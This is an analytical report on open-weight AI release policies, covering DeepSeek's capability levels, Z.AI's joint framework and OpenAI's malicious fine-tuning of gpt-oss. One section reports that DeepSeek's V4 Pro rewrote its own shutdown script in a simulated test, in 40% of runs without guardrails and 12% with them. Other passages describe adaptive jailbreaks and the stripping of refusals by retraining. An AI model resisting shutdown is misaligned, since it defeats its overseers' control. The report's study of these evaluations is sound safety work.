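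A model that DeepSeek approves for its website and API needs separate approval before its weights can be offered for download (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). Before releasing the weights, DeepSeek must test the model in all four areas without the hosted version's filters.

This guardrail-free testing leaves the model's refusal training in place. Neither Liu nor ChinaTechNews mentions DeepSeek testing a version fine-tuned to remove it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Meta now promises to do. Without such a test, the results will understate the danger.

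The test results place the model at one of three levels in each risk area:

| Level | How the model compares in that area | What DeepSeek requires before releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Matches or beats the strongest open-weight model, but is weaker than the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis, safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
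| L3 | Matches or beats the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis that shows a sufficient safety margin, an internal record of that margin, and the committee's approval |

A red line is an outcome that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The company takes its red lines from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, a general framework by Concordia AI and the research institute Shanghai AI Lab. The analysis covers where the model will run, who might misuse it and what it can do, and estimates how far the residual risk is from the red line. If DeepSeek finds that risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, choose another version of the model or try to remove the dangerous ability.

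The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. DeepSeek also keeps the people who evaluate a model organisationally independent of those who manage its release, according to ChinaTechNews. That separation should help, though the committee makes the final decision and includes product staff, who may want the release to go ahead.

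### One model at two levels

Suppose DeepSeek has a new model that is unusually good at hacking and mediocre at biology. The scores here are invented.

| Model | Hacking | Biology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest open-weight model | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Leading hosted model | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| DeepSeek's new model | 78 | 62 | 70 |

The new model is L1 in biology and L3 in hacking. DeepSeek rates each area separately because an average would have put the model at L2. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also describes the separate ratings.

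DeepSeek could approve this model for its API fairly easily, with a filter that blocks requests for attack code and a monitor that looks for suspicious accounts. The weights are harder to approve because DeepSeek can't publish the model's biology capabilities without its hacking capabilities. The same weights produce both, so the L3 rating applies to the whole release.

Suppose the red line is an attack on a national power grid by someone without expert help. Without the filters, the model breaks into small company networks but fails against well-defended ones. DeepSeek's experts must then judge whether the model is far enough below the red line, given that better tools and further training could make it more capable after release. If the committee agrees that it is, DeepSeek records the reasoning and publishes the weights. Otherwise, it can keep the model on its API and perhaps publish an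 earlier version that is worse at hacking.

### The levels move when competitors release models

Six months later, another company publishes the weights of a model that scores 80 at hacking. DeepSeek's model still scores 78 but has dropped from L3 to L1. DeepSeek can now publish the model's weights after the standard assessment, without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

This makes sense because releasing the weaker model would now add little risk. Under a fixed level, DeepSeek would be withholding capabilities that everyone already has, and would deprive researchers and defenders of the model for no benefit.

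But the rule is most lenient toward a model slightly less capable than a dangerous one that is already out. If GLM-5.3 were the strongest open-weight model at hacking, a DeepSeek model that completed slightly fewer of the Chrome attacks would be L1. Nobody can recall GLM-5.3, so the threshold for L2 can only rise. If several developers used the same rule, the one willing to take the most risk, or a company with no rule, would determine the threshold for all of them. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can also add up over successive releases, even when each one looks acceptable.

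DeepSeek's red lines don't move in this way, which limits the damage. A model that leads the open-weight field must pass an analysis based on what it could do to the world, but models behind it don't have to. DeepSeek could fix this weakness by also requiring the analysis for any model above a fixed score.

### Nobody outside needs to see the margin

DeepSeek promises to record the safety margin of an L3 model, but it doesn't promise to publish the full analysis. The policy relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits, so readers can't work out from it how much margin is "sufficient". DeepSeek will publish a statement in each model card about the risks it evaluated and why it released the model.

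Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of which steps of an attack a model can complete would help attackers choose where to use it. The Seoul commitments let companies withhold details for this reason. Once the weights are public, outsiders can also test the model themselves.

Those tests would come too late to stop a bad release, though. DeepSeek could publish the size of the margin and the kinds of test behind it without revealing dangerous details. It could also show the full analysis to an outside evaluator before the release. If it does neither, its promise about L3 models rests only on its own staff's judgment.

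The policy's status is also uncertain. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article by the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), reported that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December and included pictures of the page before and after. A later ChinaTechNews report described the policy without mentioning its removal. DeepSeek may be correcting the text or may have published it too early. If the document stays down, DeepSeek will no longer publicly stand behind the policy, and a list of published frameworks could fairly leave it out.

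### Why Concordia AI and Z.AI want lower thresholds for open weights

Under the November framework by Tse and colleagues, an open-weight developer should assess the most a skilled attacker could get out of the weights. An open-weight model can therefore pose a different risk from a hosted model with the same test score, and Tse and colleagues conclude that the open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower score.

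They judge the risk along four dimensions. These include the deployment environment (where the model runs and under what oversight), the threat source (from an ordinary user with a published jailbreak to a team as well equipped as the developer's), and the enabling capability (the ability that makes the harm possible). Releasing weights makes the same capability more dangerous because it makes the environment harder to control and gives every kind of attacker access at once.

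Open release can, however, improve the fourth dimension, societal resilience, by giving defenders a model they can adapt and run themselves. Resilience is how much harm a society can withstand, for example because its networks are well defended or its DNA suppliers check what customers order. A model crosses the threshold when the risk from the first three dimensions exceeds what society can absorb.

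Tse and colleagues ask for a "holistic judgment" based on the four rather than a formula, and they accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. This makes their framework adaptable but hard to enforce. A company that wants to publish could argue that defenders will benefit more than attackers, and nobody could easily prove it wrong in advance.

The judgment puts a model in one of three zones:

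- A green-zone model may have its weights published in full, with documentation and attention to reports of misuse. Its risk must stay acceptable even if someone maliciously fine-tunes it.
- A yellow-zone model needs a restricted or staged release. The developer might let only vetted researchers use it, or host it while deciding about the weights.
- A red-zone model stays unreleased while the developer evaluates it again.

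The condition on malicious fine-tuning makes the green zone hard to qualify for. A model that can help with a weapon but refuses to wouldn't qualify, because refusals are easy to remove. In the yellow zone, Framework 2.0 relies on identity checks, filters and oversight of deployment for hosted models, but the developer loses all of these when it releases the weights. Tse and colleagues can offer ways to delay or restrict an open release, but few ways to make a full release safer.

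They also ask developers to do more testing than the reports on DeepSeek's policy describe. They say that open-weight release requires testing under adversarial fine-tuning and that auditors need full access to the model's weights and internal states.

### Did Z.AI adopt its own framework?

On the public evidence, Z.AI has not published a safety framework of its own. Three of its employees helped write the document, and the company put its name on it, but the text is guidance for open-weight developers in general. It "recommends" measures and invites others to build on them. It does not commit Z.AI to classify its next model by zone or to withhold the model if it falls in the red zone, as a company policy would.

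Z.AI promised in Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025. The joint document has much of the content the Seoul commitments called for, including unacceptable outcomes borrowed from Framework 2.0 and a procedure for models that approach them, but it does not commit Z.AI to following that procedure. On a strict reading, the promise was still unmet in December 2026. If the joint document counts, Z.AI met it about 21 months late. Z.AI could settle the question with a short statement that it will apply the framework to its own releases.

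Z.AI had already changed its conduct by then. When it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it cited the danger that people could use the model for attack as well as defence. Vetted security partners tested the model first in controlled settings. Other users then got access, including through the API, and Z.AI published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. The delay lasted only two weeks, but it gave partners a chance to find problems while the company could still fix them for everyone.

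Tse and colleagues present this release as an example of choosing the right channel. They don't assign GLM-5.3 to a zone, but it seems unlikely to have been green when Z.AI published the weights, because it was good at hacking and others could easily remove its safeguards. Perhaps Z.AI judged the risk acceptable because defenders would benefit too, but it hasn't published a comparison of the risks and benefits. The example shows that Z.AI was willing to delay a release for safety, but it is weaker evidence that Z.AI would cancel one.

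### What Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot disclosed

Alibaba and Tencent announced in late 2026 that they would reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models to lower the risks of releasing the weights, according to 观察者网. This is a relevant safeguard but not a safety framework, because neither announcement, as reported, included a level of ability that would stop a release or a plan for what happens if the measure fails.

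As a safeguard, filtering the training data would last longer than refusal training, but it might also make the models worse at defending networks and writing secure code. Alibaba could also withhold the weights of its more dangerous models. It already keeps its best Qwen models private and publishes the weights of smaller ones, such as Qwen4-35B-A3B, which it released in early December.

Moonshot AI has no known safety framework. It has continued to release the weights of strong models, and outside evaluators have compared other models with its Kimi K3. Of the three companies, two described a measure against one risk, and none published capability thresholds.

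### The shutdown test came too late to be the cause

Concordia AI published an unflattering test result for DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 model on 25 November, just before DeepSeek's policy appeared. The timing suggests a possible connection. In a simulated shutdown, the model rewrote the script that would have switched it off. It did this in 40% of cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Some accounts give later dates for the result, but these refer to press coverage, which began around 28 November.

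That left eight days before the policy appeared, hardly enough time to set up a committee and write detailed release rules. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), published by the technology site Zhidongxi, reports that DeepSeek itself had commissioned the test. The policy therefore looks more like part of the same plan as the test than a response to a scandal. *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本* (范, 2026) reports that Concordia AI designed and ran the test independently and that DeepSeek could not change the conclusions.

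Concordia AI compared V4 Pro with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an earlier DeepSeek model. V4 Pro could help users find and exploit software flaws, but couldn't complete a whole attack on a real online target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology measures. In all five areas tested, its dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models. If DeepSeek's own tests gave the same results, V4 Pro would be rated L1 in every area, and the new policy would hardly have affected its release.

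Testers also attacked the model with adaptive jailbreaks, which change in response to its answers. These attacks lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. People who download the model can leave the guardrails out, so these results support DeepSeek's decision to judge the two channels separately.

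The shutdown result also raises doubts about the decision to leave loss of control out of the framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI in the same month. Tse and colleagues left it out because they saw no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. But V4 Pro rewrote the script more than three times as often without guardrails, which is how a downloaded copy might run. This difference may not carry over to real use, because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, and it had little ability to copy itself or act secretly for long. The result is still a reason to test open-weight models for loss of control, as DeepSeek says it will.

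### Stronger models and a ready-made template

Chinese developers had more reason to be cautious in 2026 than in 2024. *Red Lines* (2026), a June report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, counted at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable open-weight systems and called them a serious and growing threat to American security. The center focuses on national security, so it has reason to stress the danger, but the hacking results for GLM-5.3 are also evidence of it.

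This explanation fits Z.AI's behaviour well. The company had a model close to the frontier in hacking, cited that danger and delayed releasing the weights. The explanation fits DeepSeek's timing less well, because V4 Pro trailed in every area. DeepSeek may have been preparing for its next model, since a company that expects to reach L3 has good reason to write its rules beforehand. Alibaba and Tencent also acted on the risk of hacking, the area where open-weight models had come closest to the frontier.

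Concordia AI also links the two documents. It co-wrote Framework 2.0, wrote the open-weight framework with Z.AI, and tested V4 Pro for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's introduction lists the benefits of open weights in almost the same order as the framework by Tse and colleagues: faster research, economic innovation, more transparency, local control of data, and defences that reduce dependence on a single provider. Both documents also present the decision as which release channel suits a model, rather than whether to release it at all.

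DeepSeek probably drew on the joint framework or a draft of it. Concordia AI had held workshops on the subject in Paris and Shanghai earlier in the year, so developers had time to learn what such a policy might contain. The joint framework also made a policy easier to write, because it was a template for companies that release weights. Most earlier frameworks assumed that the developer would keep control of the model. The lack of a suitable template may have delayed open-weight developers a little, though Meta wrote its own framework without one in early 2025.

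### Pressure from governments

The timing of state guidance also fits. TC260, China's main standards committee for cybersecurity, issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025 and version 3.0 a year later. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), many leading Chinese experts worked on version 2.0, and Alibaba and Huawei are among the companies acknowledged. Carnegie suggests that it could become a basis for future policy. Tse and colleagues cite TC260's advice that open-source developers and communities should strengthen their rules on risk disclosure, prohibited uses and security duties.

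DeepSeek's committee also looks like a response to Chinese regulation. National rules on ethics review in science and technology, in force since December 2023, require review committees to have at least seven members and a chair, as DeepSeek's does. But when DeepSeek published its policy, those rules were three years old and version 2.0 of the governance framework had been out for more than a year, so they help explain the policy's form better than its timing.

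Beijing's proposal for export controls on AI is a more likely explanation for the timing. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an October opinion piece, argued that the government wasn't cutting off the supply of open models but was making clear that it could. The threat is most serious for open-weight developers, because they can't keep their weights inside the country after publishing them, whereas a company that hosts its models can comply by blocking foreign customers. A developer could point to a policy of withholding only its most dangerous models as an argument against a broader ban. This motive is plausible, but no one at DeepSeek has publicly given it as a reason.

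European law might also have contributed. DeepSeek uses the term "systemic risk", as the EU's AI Act does, and its four risk areas closely match those in the European Code of Practice. But Framework 2.0 covers the same areas, so DeepSeek could have taken the list from there.

There is less evidence that talks between the United States and China prompted the policy. Liu and 观察者网 both compare it with recent announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither mentions diplomacy. OpenAI described its risk controls on 18 November, and Amodei called for limits on AI's role in its own development on 30 November. DeepSeek must have started work on its policy before either announcement. The American companies may have made a safety policy seem more normal for a leading developer, but they didn't prompt this one.

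### Where release strategy comes in

Most of these pressures could also have led a company that only hosts its models to publish. The evidence about open release comes mainly from what the Chinese developers wrote. DeepSeek set stricter conditions for releasing weights than for hosted access, Z.AI helped write an argument for lower thresholds, and Alibaba and Tencent said they reduced hacking abilities because they were releasing the weights. These companies evidently see open release as a separate safety problem.

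DeepSeek's choices also fit the argument that safety promises are more burdensome for open-weight developers. It set its levels relative to other companies' models, left the required margin vague and kept hosted access available for a model whose weights it withholds. Each choice makes a promise less burdensome for an open-weight developer. The fit is imperfect because Microsoft also measures its models against what is already available, hosted companies use vague thresholds too, and DeepSeek had been selling API access for more than two years. A growing hosted business may have made the policy easier to accept, but there is no sign that it determined when DeepSeek published.

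A comparison within China gives less support to the idea that open release caused the delay. ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent have all kept important models private, and none had a framework in METR's comparison either. If giving away weights had been the main obstacle, these companies should have published first. Instead, the first known documents came from DeepSeek and Z.AI, which release the weights of their best models, though one document is joint guidance and the other disappeared from its company's website within a day.

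## How do companies that release both ways apply their frameworks to open weights?

Companies that release open weights differ from those that don't in country, size and much else, so the effect of release strategy is hard to isolate by comparing them. Studying a company that both sells hosted access and gives weights away avoids most of that problem, because the same managers and testers handle both. If a framework is harder to follow for open models, such a company might exempt them, set looser rules for them or stop releasing them. OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Amazon all have frameworks and have released some weights, and OpenAI has published an unusually full account of one decision about releasing weights.

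### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to the text METR quotes, OpenAI won't deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI can't rely on filters or account bans for a downloaded copy, so before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, it asked whether someone else could retrain the model to reach High.

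Few reports on earlier open models had addressed that question. OpenAI cites the reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, which estimated harm from how often the released model refused unsafe requests.

OpenAI imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, a computing budget in the millions of dollars and the ability to collect specialist data, but without the means to train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. It then took the attacker's role and fine-tuned gpt-oss using its own best methods of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning.

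In one round of training, OpenAI rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while scores on general tests held up. OpenAI also trained one version for biology, with a web browser and specialist material, and another for hacking, on 264 capture-the-flag exercises. It left out the framework's third area, AI self-improvement, because it judged the model to be far from that threshold.

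### What the tests found

Refusals had hidden some of the model's abilities in biology. The version meant for release scored zero on long-answer questions about creating a biological threat because it refused to answer them. The retrained version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that.

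OpenAI compared the biology version with o3, one of its strongest closed models at the time, and with the open-weight rivals DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, helped run four more tests.

| Compared with | Result for the biology version of gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| o3 with its refusals removed, OpenAI's tests | One point ahead on practical laboratory knowledge, behind on the other three tests |
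| Open-weight rivals, OpenAI's tests | Clearly ahead on one test, level or slightly ahead on the other three |
| o3, SecureBio's tests | About level on average |
| DeepSeek R1 with a web browser, SecureBio's tests | About 3 to 5 points ahead on average |

Zhang's figure for practical knowledge, 1.2 points behind o3, may be for a different version of the model.

The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI didn't retrain those models. DeepSeek's might have improved as much with the same retraining.

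Training gpt-oss to hack achieved little. Every version scored below o3, and no model, including o3, got through any of the five simulated networks without hints. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. Most failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time or sticking with a promising approach, and more hacking practice didn't fix those.

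OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model didn't reach High in hacking or biology, according to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss. That conclusion looks much more certain for hacking than for biology. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold, and the retrained gpt-oss roughly matched o3 in SecureBio's tests. OpenAI hasn't published exactly where the threshold lies, so outsiders can't tell exactly how far below it the retrained model was in biology.

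### METR's review

METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so a model's score on the fourth, which tested finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, seemed especially important to whether OpenAI would call it High. METR asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it judged the evidence as a whole. OpenAI later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore check gpt-oss's scores but not how OpenAI concluded from them that the model was "below High".

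METR made 17 recommendations and called six urgent. It counts five of the urgent ones as carried out and the sixth, a request for criteria, as partly addressed. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17, but METR's table adds up to eight. Some changes were substantial. For example, OpenAI corrected a version of the laboratory-procedure test that had overestimated performance, reran the test, and added training material closer to it.

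The review was narrow in scope. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether the company should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to a confidential draft, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

METR also points to a gap in OpenAI's threat model. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate work and publish the new weights, which an attacker could then build on. The start-up could have more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker and no bad intentions. OpenAI also acknowledges that its training sets were small, its tools were simple, and it didn't try putting back the biology material it had filtered out of the original training data. Each of these limits could leave room for someone else to draw more capability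 from the model than OpenAI did.

### One threshold, two channels

In July 2025, less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent as a hosted product and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. The two releases are about as close to a controlled comparison as the subject offers, because the same company applied the same framework to both. OpenAI could protect the hosted model with filters and monitoring, but it had no comparable safeguards for gpt-oss, as it had just shown by removing the model's refusals itself. In practice, the High threshold was therefore the limit for releasing open weights, while a hosted model could pass it with more safeguards.

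OpenAI also emphasized marginal risk more than in earlier releases, because it couldn't intervene once people had the weights, but it kept the fixed threshold. Like Tse and colleagues, OpenAI warns that small steps can add up until a series of open releases reaches High or beyond.

OpenAI's later open releases include gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models retrained from gpt-oss to check text against a written policy. Thinking Machines Lab cites it as an example of a defensive tool that people can build from open weights. OpenAI has kept its flagship models closed.

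### Thresholds at Google, Amazon and Nvidia

The frameworks differ in what they compare a model with, which matters a great deal for a company that releases weights when many other developers' weights are already available.

| Company | When a model's help with biological weapons crosses the threshold | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Novices get meaningful help in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
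| Google | Attackers with low to medium resources could cause additional harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |
| Amazon | A non-expert could reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Publicly available research and tools |
| Nvidia | No capability threshold | None |

None of the Google thresholds that METR quotes distinguishes between Gemini, which Google hosts, and Gemma, which anyone can download. Google's baseline is strict for open weights because, if Google applies it to Gemma as written, the company can't excuse a dangerous Gemma by pointing to a Chinese model that is already available. The report on the first Gemma measured refusals, but refusals don't show how close a retrained copy would come to such a threshold. METR's quotations date from December 2025 and may be out of date, since both Google and OpenAI are on the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 list of companies with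 new or updated frameworks. The institute found that the new or updated frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits and a clear account of who makes decisions.

Nvidia's framework sorts models by their capabilities, intended use and autonomy. METR finds that it sets conditions for halting development but none for halting deployment. Deployment conditions are arguably more important for Nvidia than development conditions, because it publishes the weights of its Nemotron models and can't undo publication.

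Amazon's framework has no separate rule for open weights. Amazon first tests a model's maximum capabilities. If the model crosses a threshold, Amazon adds safeguards, tests whether they hold, and doesn't deploy the model until they do. The safeguards it lists include filters on requests and answers, quick fixes for newly discovered jailbreaks, and training meant to resist malicious fine-tuning by customers. Only the training carries over to a downloaded copy. Amazon also promises to protect the weights of a model that crosses a threshold from unauthorised access. These rules make it almost impossible to publish the weights of such a model, unless its built-in safeguards withstand retraining far better than the ones researchers have tested. They don't restrict publishing the weights of models below the thresholds.

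### Amazon's first open-weight model

Amazon wrote those rules when it kept its own models' weights private. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) applied them to Nova Premier, then the company's most capable multimodal model, using automated tests, expert attackers and uplift studies. The safeguards they considered included filters and monitoring, which work only on a hosted model.

On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, a model for programming and long office tasks. It is the company's first internally developed open-weight model, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Customers can download it or use it through Bedrock, Amazon's hosted service (Millward, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, 2026). In its framework, Amazon promises that the documentation for a new frontier model will include information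 about the model's safety evaluations. Amazon's announcement (2026) leads with coding scores, speed and price, so the place to look for that information is Ergo's documentation.

The hacking result matters most for Ergo. GLM-5.3 is the open-weight model that came close to Claude Mythos Preview at attacking Chrome. Ergo beats it at coding, by 65.4 to 44.3 on Amazon's private test and by 74.2 to 69.5 on the public test DeepSWE. Coding and hacking are different skills, but they overlap enough to make it a serious question whether Ergo is also good at hacking.

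Amazon's answer could depend on what it compares Ergo with. Its hacking threshold covers help beyond that of "other publicly available research or tools". If GLM-5.3 counts as such a tool, Ergo might add little and stay below the threshold, however capable it is. If the comparison is with a search engine, Ergo could be well above the threshold. The framework gives internet search as an example but leaves open whether other companies' models count.

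### Thinking Machines Lab's path to open weights

Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, offers its first model, Inkling, both ways. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company published Inkling's weights in July 2026 and also lets customers fine-tune the model on its hosted platform, Tinker.

For future models, Thinking Machines Lab proposes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* to choose at each step the most open option that the evidence supports. Defenders would use a strong model first so that they could patch their systems. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it into security tools, and vetted researchers could study its internals. The public would get a monitored, hosted version before anyone could download the weights. The distinctive stage is hosted fine-tuning, which lets customers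 adapt a model almost as freely as if they had the weights, while the company can still monitor them and cut them off. The company accepts that this allows more serious misuse than ordinary hosted access, but considers it less risky than releasing the weights. It stresses that the stages need not end in open weights.

For Inkling, the company mainly asked whether the weights would add risk beyond existing open-weight models. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and retrained the model to comply with harmful requests. The retrained version performed comparably to other open models on weapons and hacking tasks. The company also argues that being less capable than the most dangerous open model isn't enough by itself, because a weaker model could still be easier to customise or to use with images and sound. The company therefore considered those features too.

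The proposal falls short of a frontier safety framework because it has no capability thresholds and no conditions for stopping a release. The company says it will publish a more detailed version with stop conditions. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs. Inkling also did not go through every proposed stage, since the weights and hosted fine-tuning were both available at launch. Inkling-Small came closer to following the proposal, because the company held back its weights until it finished testing.

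The proposal also suits the company's business, because if the company has to withhold a model's weights, it can still charge customers for fine-tuning that model on Tinker. A fallback like this reduces the revenue a company would lose by keeping a promise to withhold weights.

### Do these companies keep their strongest models closed?

OpenAI and Google have closed models that are stronger than their open ones, and Meta has had one since April 2026. Amazon's position is less clear, because its announcement doesn't compare Ergo with any of Amazon's closed models. Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab have no known closed model that is stronger than their open ones. It is more consistently true that the American companies' open models trail the best closed models from any company. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) makes this point, and *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports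 that an Amazon executive has conceded it for Ergo.

Amazon's own figures show how much the distance depends on the test:

| Model | Weights | Amazon's private coding test | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Private | 85.3 | 71.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Private | 80.8 | 71.2 |
| Ergo | Downloadable | 65.4 | 74.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Downloadable | 58.6 | 77.9 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Downloadable | 51.3 | 67.3 |
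| Muse Spark Open | Downloadable | 28.1 | 56.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Downloadable | 4.1 | 3.7 |

On the private test, Ergo is 20 points behind Opus 5.5. Amazon considers that test more objective because the company keeps the tasks out of training, though it also wrote them. On DeepSWE, Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro both beat Opus 5.5. Nemotron 3 Ultra is so far behind on both tests that a hacking threshold would hardly have constrained it.

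A model can trail the leading models and still exceed a threshold. There is less evidence that these companies' open-weight models are below a threshold than that they trail the leaders. OpenAI published its tests of gpt-oss but not the exact threshold. Meta reported that Muse Spark Open met its thresholds after extra safety training. Thinking Machines Lab compared Inkling with other companies' models but had no threshold to measure it against.

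Where the pattern does hold, a firm loses little by publishing a framework. In the earlier invented example, publishing a framework was worth 10 to each firm, and the hosted firm's expected loss from it was 6. Suppose that firm also gains 60 by giving away a weaker model, and sees a 5% chance that this model will cross a threshold. The expected loss rises by 0.05 × 60 = 3, to 9, and the firm still publishes. At a 10% chance the total is 12, and it doesn't. OpenAI expected the risk to grow. It wrote in 2025 that even small open models might reach its High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

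OpenAI's rules for open weights are also easy for it to follow because it sells access to its best models and would be unlikely to give them away even without a framework. The rules seldom forbid anything it wants to do, and nobody outside the company has seen what it would do if they did.

The small burden of applying a framework to open models can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI and Amazon published their frameworks before they released gpt-oss and Ergo, when their businesses rested on hosted access, so that can't have been what persuaded them. They kept the frameworks after they began releasing weights, which suggests that the added burden was manageable. Alibaba keeps its best Qwen models private and releases smaller ones, much as Google does, so a framework should be about as small a burden for it, but it still had none in METR's December 2025 comparison. OpenAI, Google and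 Amazon had promised in Seoul to publish one, and Nvidia made the same promise later, but Alibaba never did.

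## Do threshold-and-safeguard frameworks favour companies that sell hosted access?

OpenAI, Google and Amazon can follow their own rules for open weights fairly easily, because each sells hosted access and loses little by keeping a dangerous model private. Critics of safety frameworks argue that companies with private weights wrote rules that suit themselves, and that lawmakers now hold everyone else to those rules.

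The August 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers makes this argument most directly. It says that open-weight developers have little to guide them except unsettled standards, disputed frameworks, unclear thresholds and practices that come mainly from companies with closed models. It concludes that these rules "put open models at a significant disadvantage".

History offers some support for the charge. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were the first leading developers to publish frameworks, and all three kept the weights of their best models private. When a model crosses a threshold, their frameworks rely mostly on securing the weights and on controls that only a host can run. If courts and regulators then treat the frameworks as the measure of reasonable care, a developer that can't run those controls may look negligent even if it tested its models carefully.

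AI Frontiers warns that this could end in "digital feudalism", with businesses and public agencies renting essential technology from a handful of companies. Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026) reports that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also worries about leaving the most powerful systems to a few firms.

The charge combines three claims: that frameworks burden open-weight firms more, that this was intended, and that the extra burden is unjustified. Someone can accept one of these and reject the others.

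### Do frameworks cost open-weight firms more?

Threshold-and-safeguard frameworks usually favour companies that sell hosted access when a model is above a capability threshold. In the summer of 2025, for example, OpenAI could sell ChatGPT Agent at the High level in biology but had to show that its open-weight model, gpt-oss, was below that level. Z.AI, which publishes weights itself, accepts the point. The framework it wrote with Concordia AI states that many existing protocols assume a developer can restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a release (Tse and colleagues).

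Below the threshold, the difference is much smaller. Both kinds of firm have to test the model and record the results. An open-weight developer should also retrain its model to find the worst that others could do with it. This takes staff and computing power, but the expense is modest for a company that could afford to train the model.

A defender of the frameworks would reply that the burden comes from releasing the weights, not from the frameworks. Even without a framework, a developer that wanted to avoid helping with a biological weapon would have to settle every doubt before publishing the weights, because it couldn't correct a mistake afterwards. AI Frontiers concedes part of this, acknowledging that an open model is, all else equal, easier to misuse or modify than its closed equivalent.

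Mark MacCarthy, a philosopher and technology-policy scholar, argues that companies should have to reduce a model's risks to acceptable levels whether or not they make a "separate business decision" to publish its weights (MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). Each company would choose how to reach that result.

MacCarthy's rule is more neutral than a list of required safeguards. For example, two developers might have models that could both help someone make a pathogen. One filters requests to its hosted model. The other removes the relevant biology from its training data, confirms that retraining doesn't easily bring it back, and publishes the weights. The second developer fails a rule that requires filters and monitoring, even if its model is the safer of the two, but could pass MacCarthy's.

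Existing frameworks mix required results with required methods. Meta's sets a level of residual risk and leaves room for different safeguards, whereas the safeguards Amazon lists are mostly controls for a hosted service. The rule itself adds to the burden on open-weight firms when it requires a method that only a host can use. When it requires a result, these firms still face a heavier burden, but the reason is that fewer safeguards work after a model is downloaded.

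MacCarthy is less convincing on what should count towards that result. He notes that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or by training a new model on the closed one's answers, so he sees no reason to excuse open-weight developers from installing them. That is fair, but a regulator who gave an open-weight model full credit for its refusals would be approving a version that attackers need not use. Under a neutral duty, regulators would have to judge each model in the form a capable attacker could obtain, which will usually be harder on open-weight models.

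Voluntary frameworks also place no burden on companies that don't adopt them, and any burden they do impose hasn't kept open-weight models from finding customers. Hall reports Mozilla's finding that in August 2026 seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, were Chinese and open-weight. Few of their developers had a framework.

### Did the authors design them to?

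There is good evidence that the companies that wrote the first frameworks had hosted models in mind. They were writing rules for their own products, and their best products were hosted. Anthropic, for example, had no plans to release weights in 2023, so it had little reason to work out how it would do so.

There is no comparable evidence that they meant to burden competitors. A voluntary framework is also poorly suited to that purpose, because it binds only the company that publishes it. Anthropic's promise to pause training could have cost Anthropic money but imposed no cost on Meta, which was free to write its own framework around downloadable models and did so.

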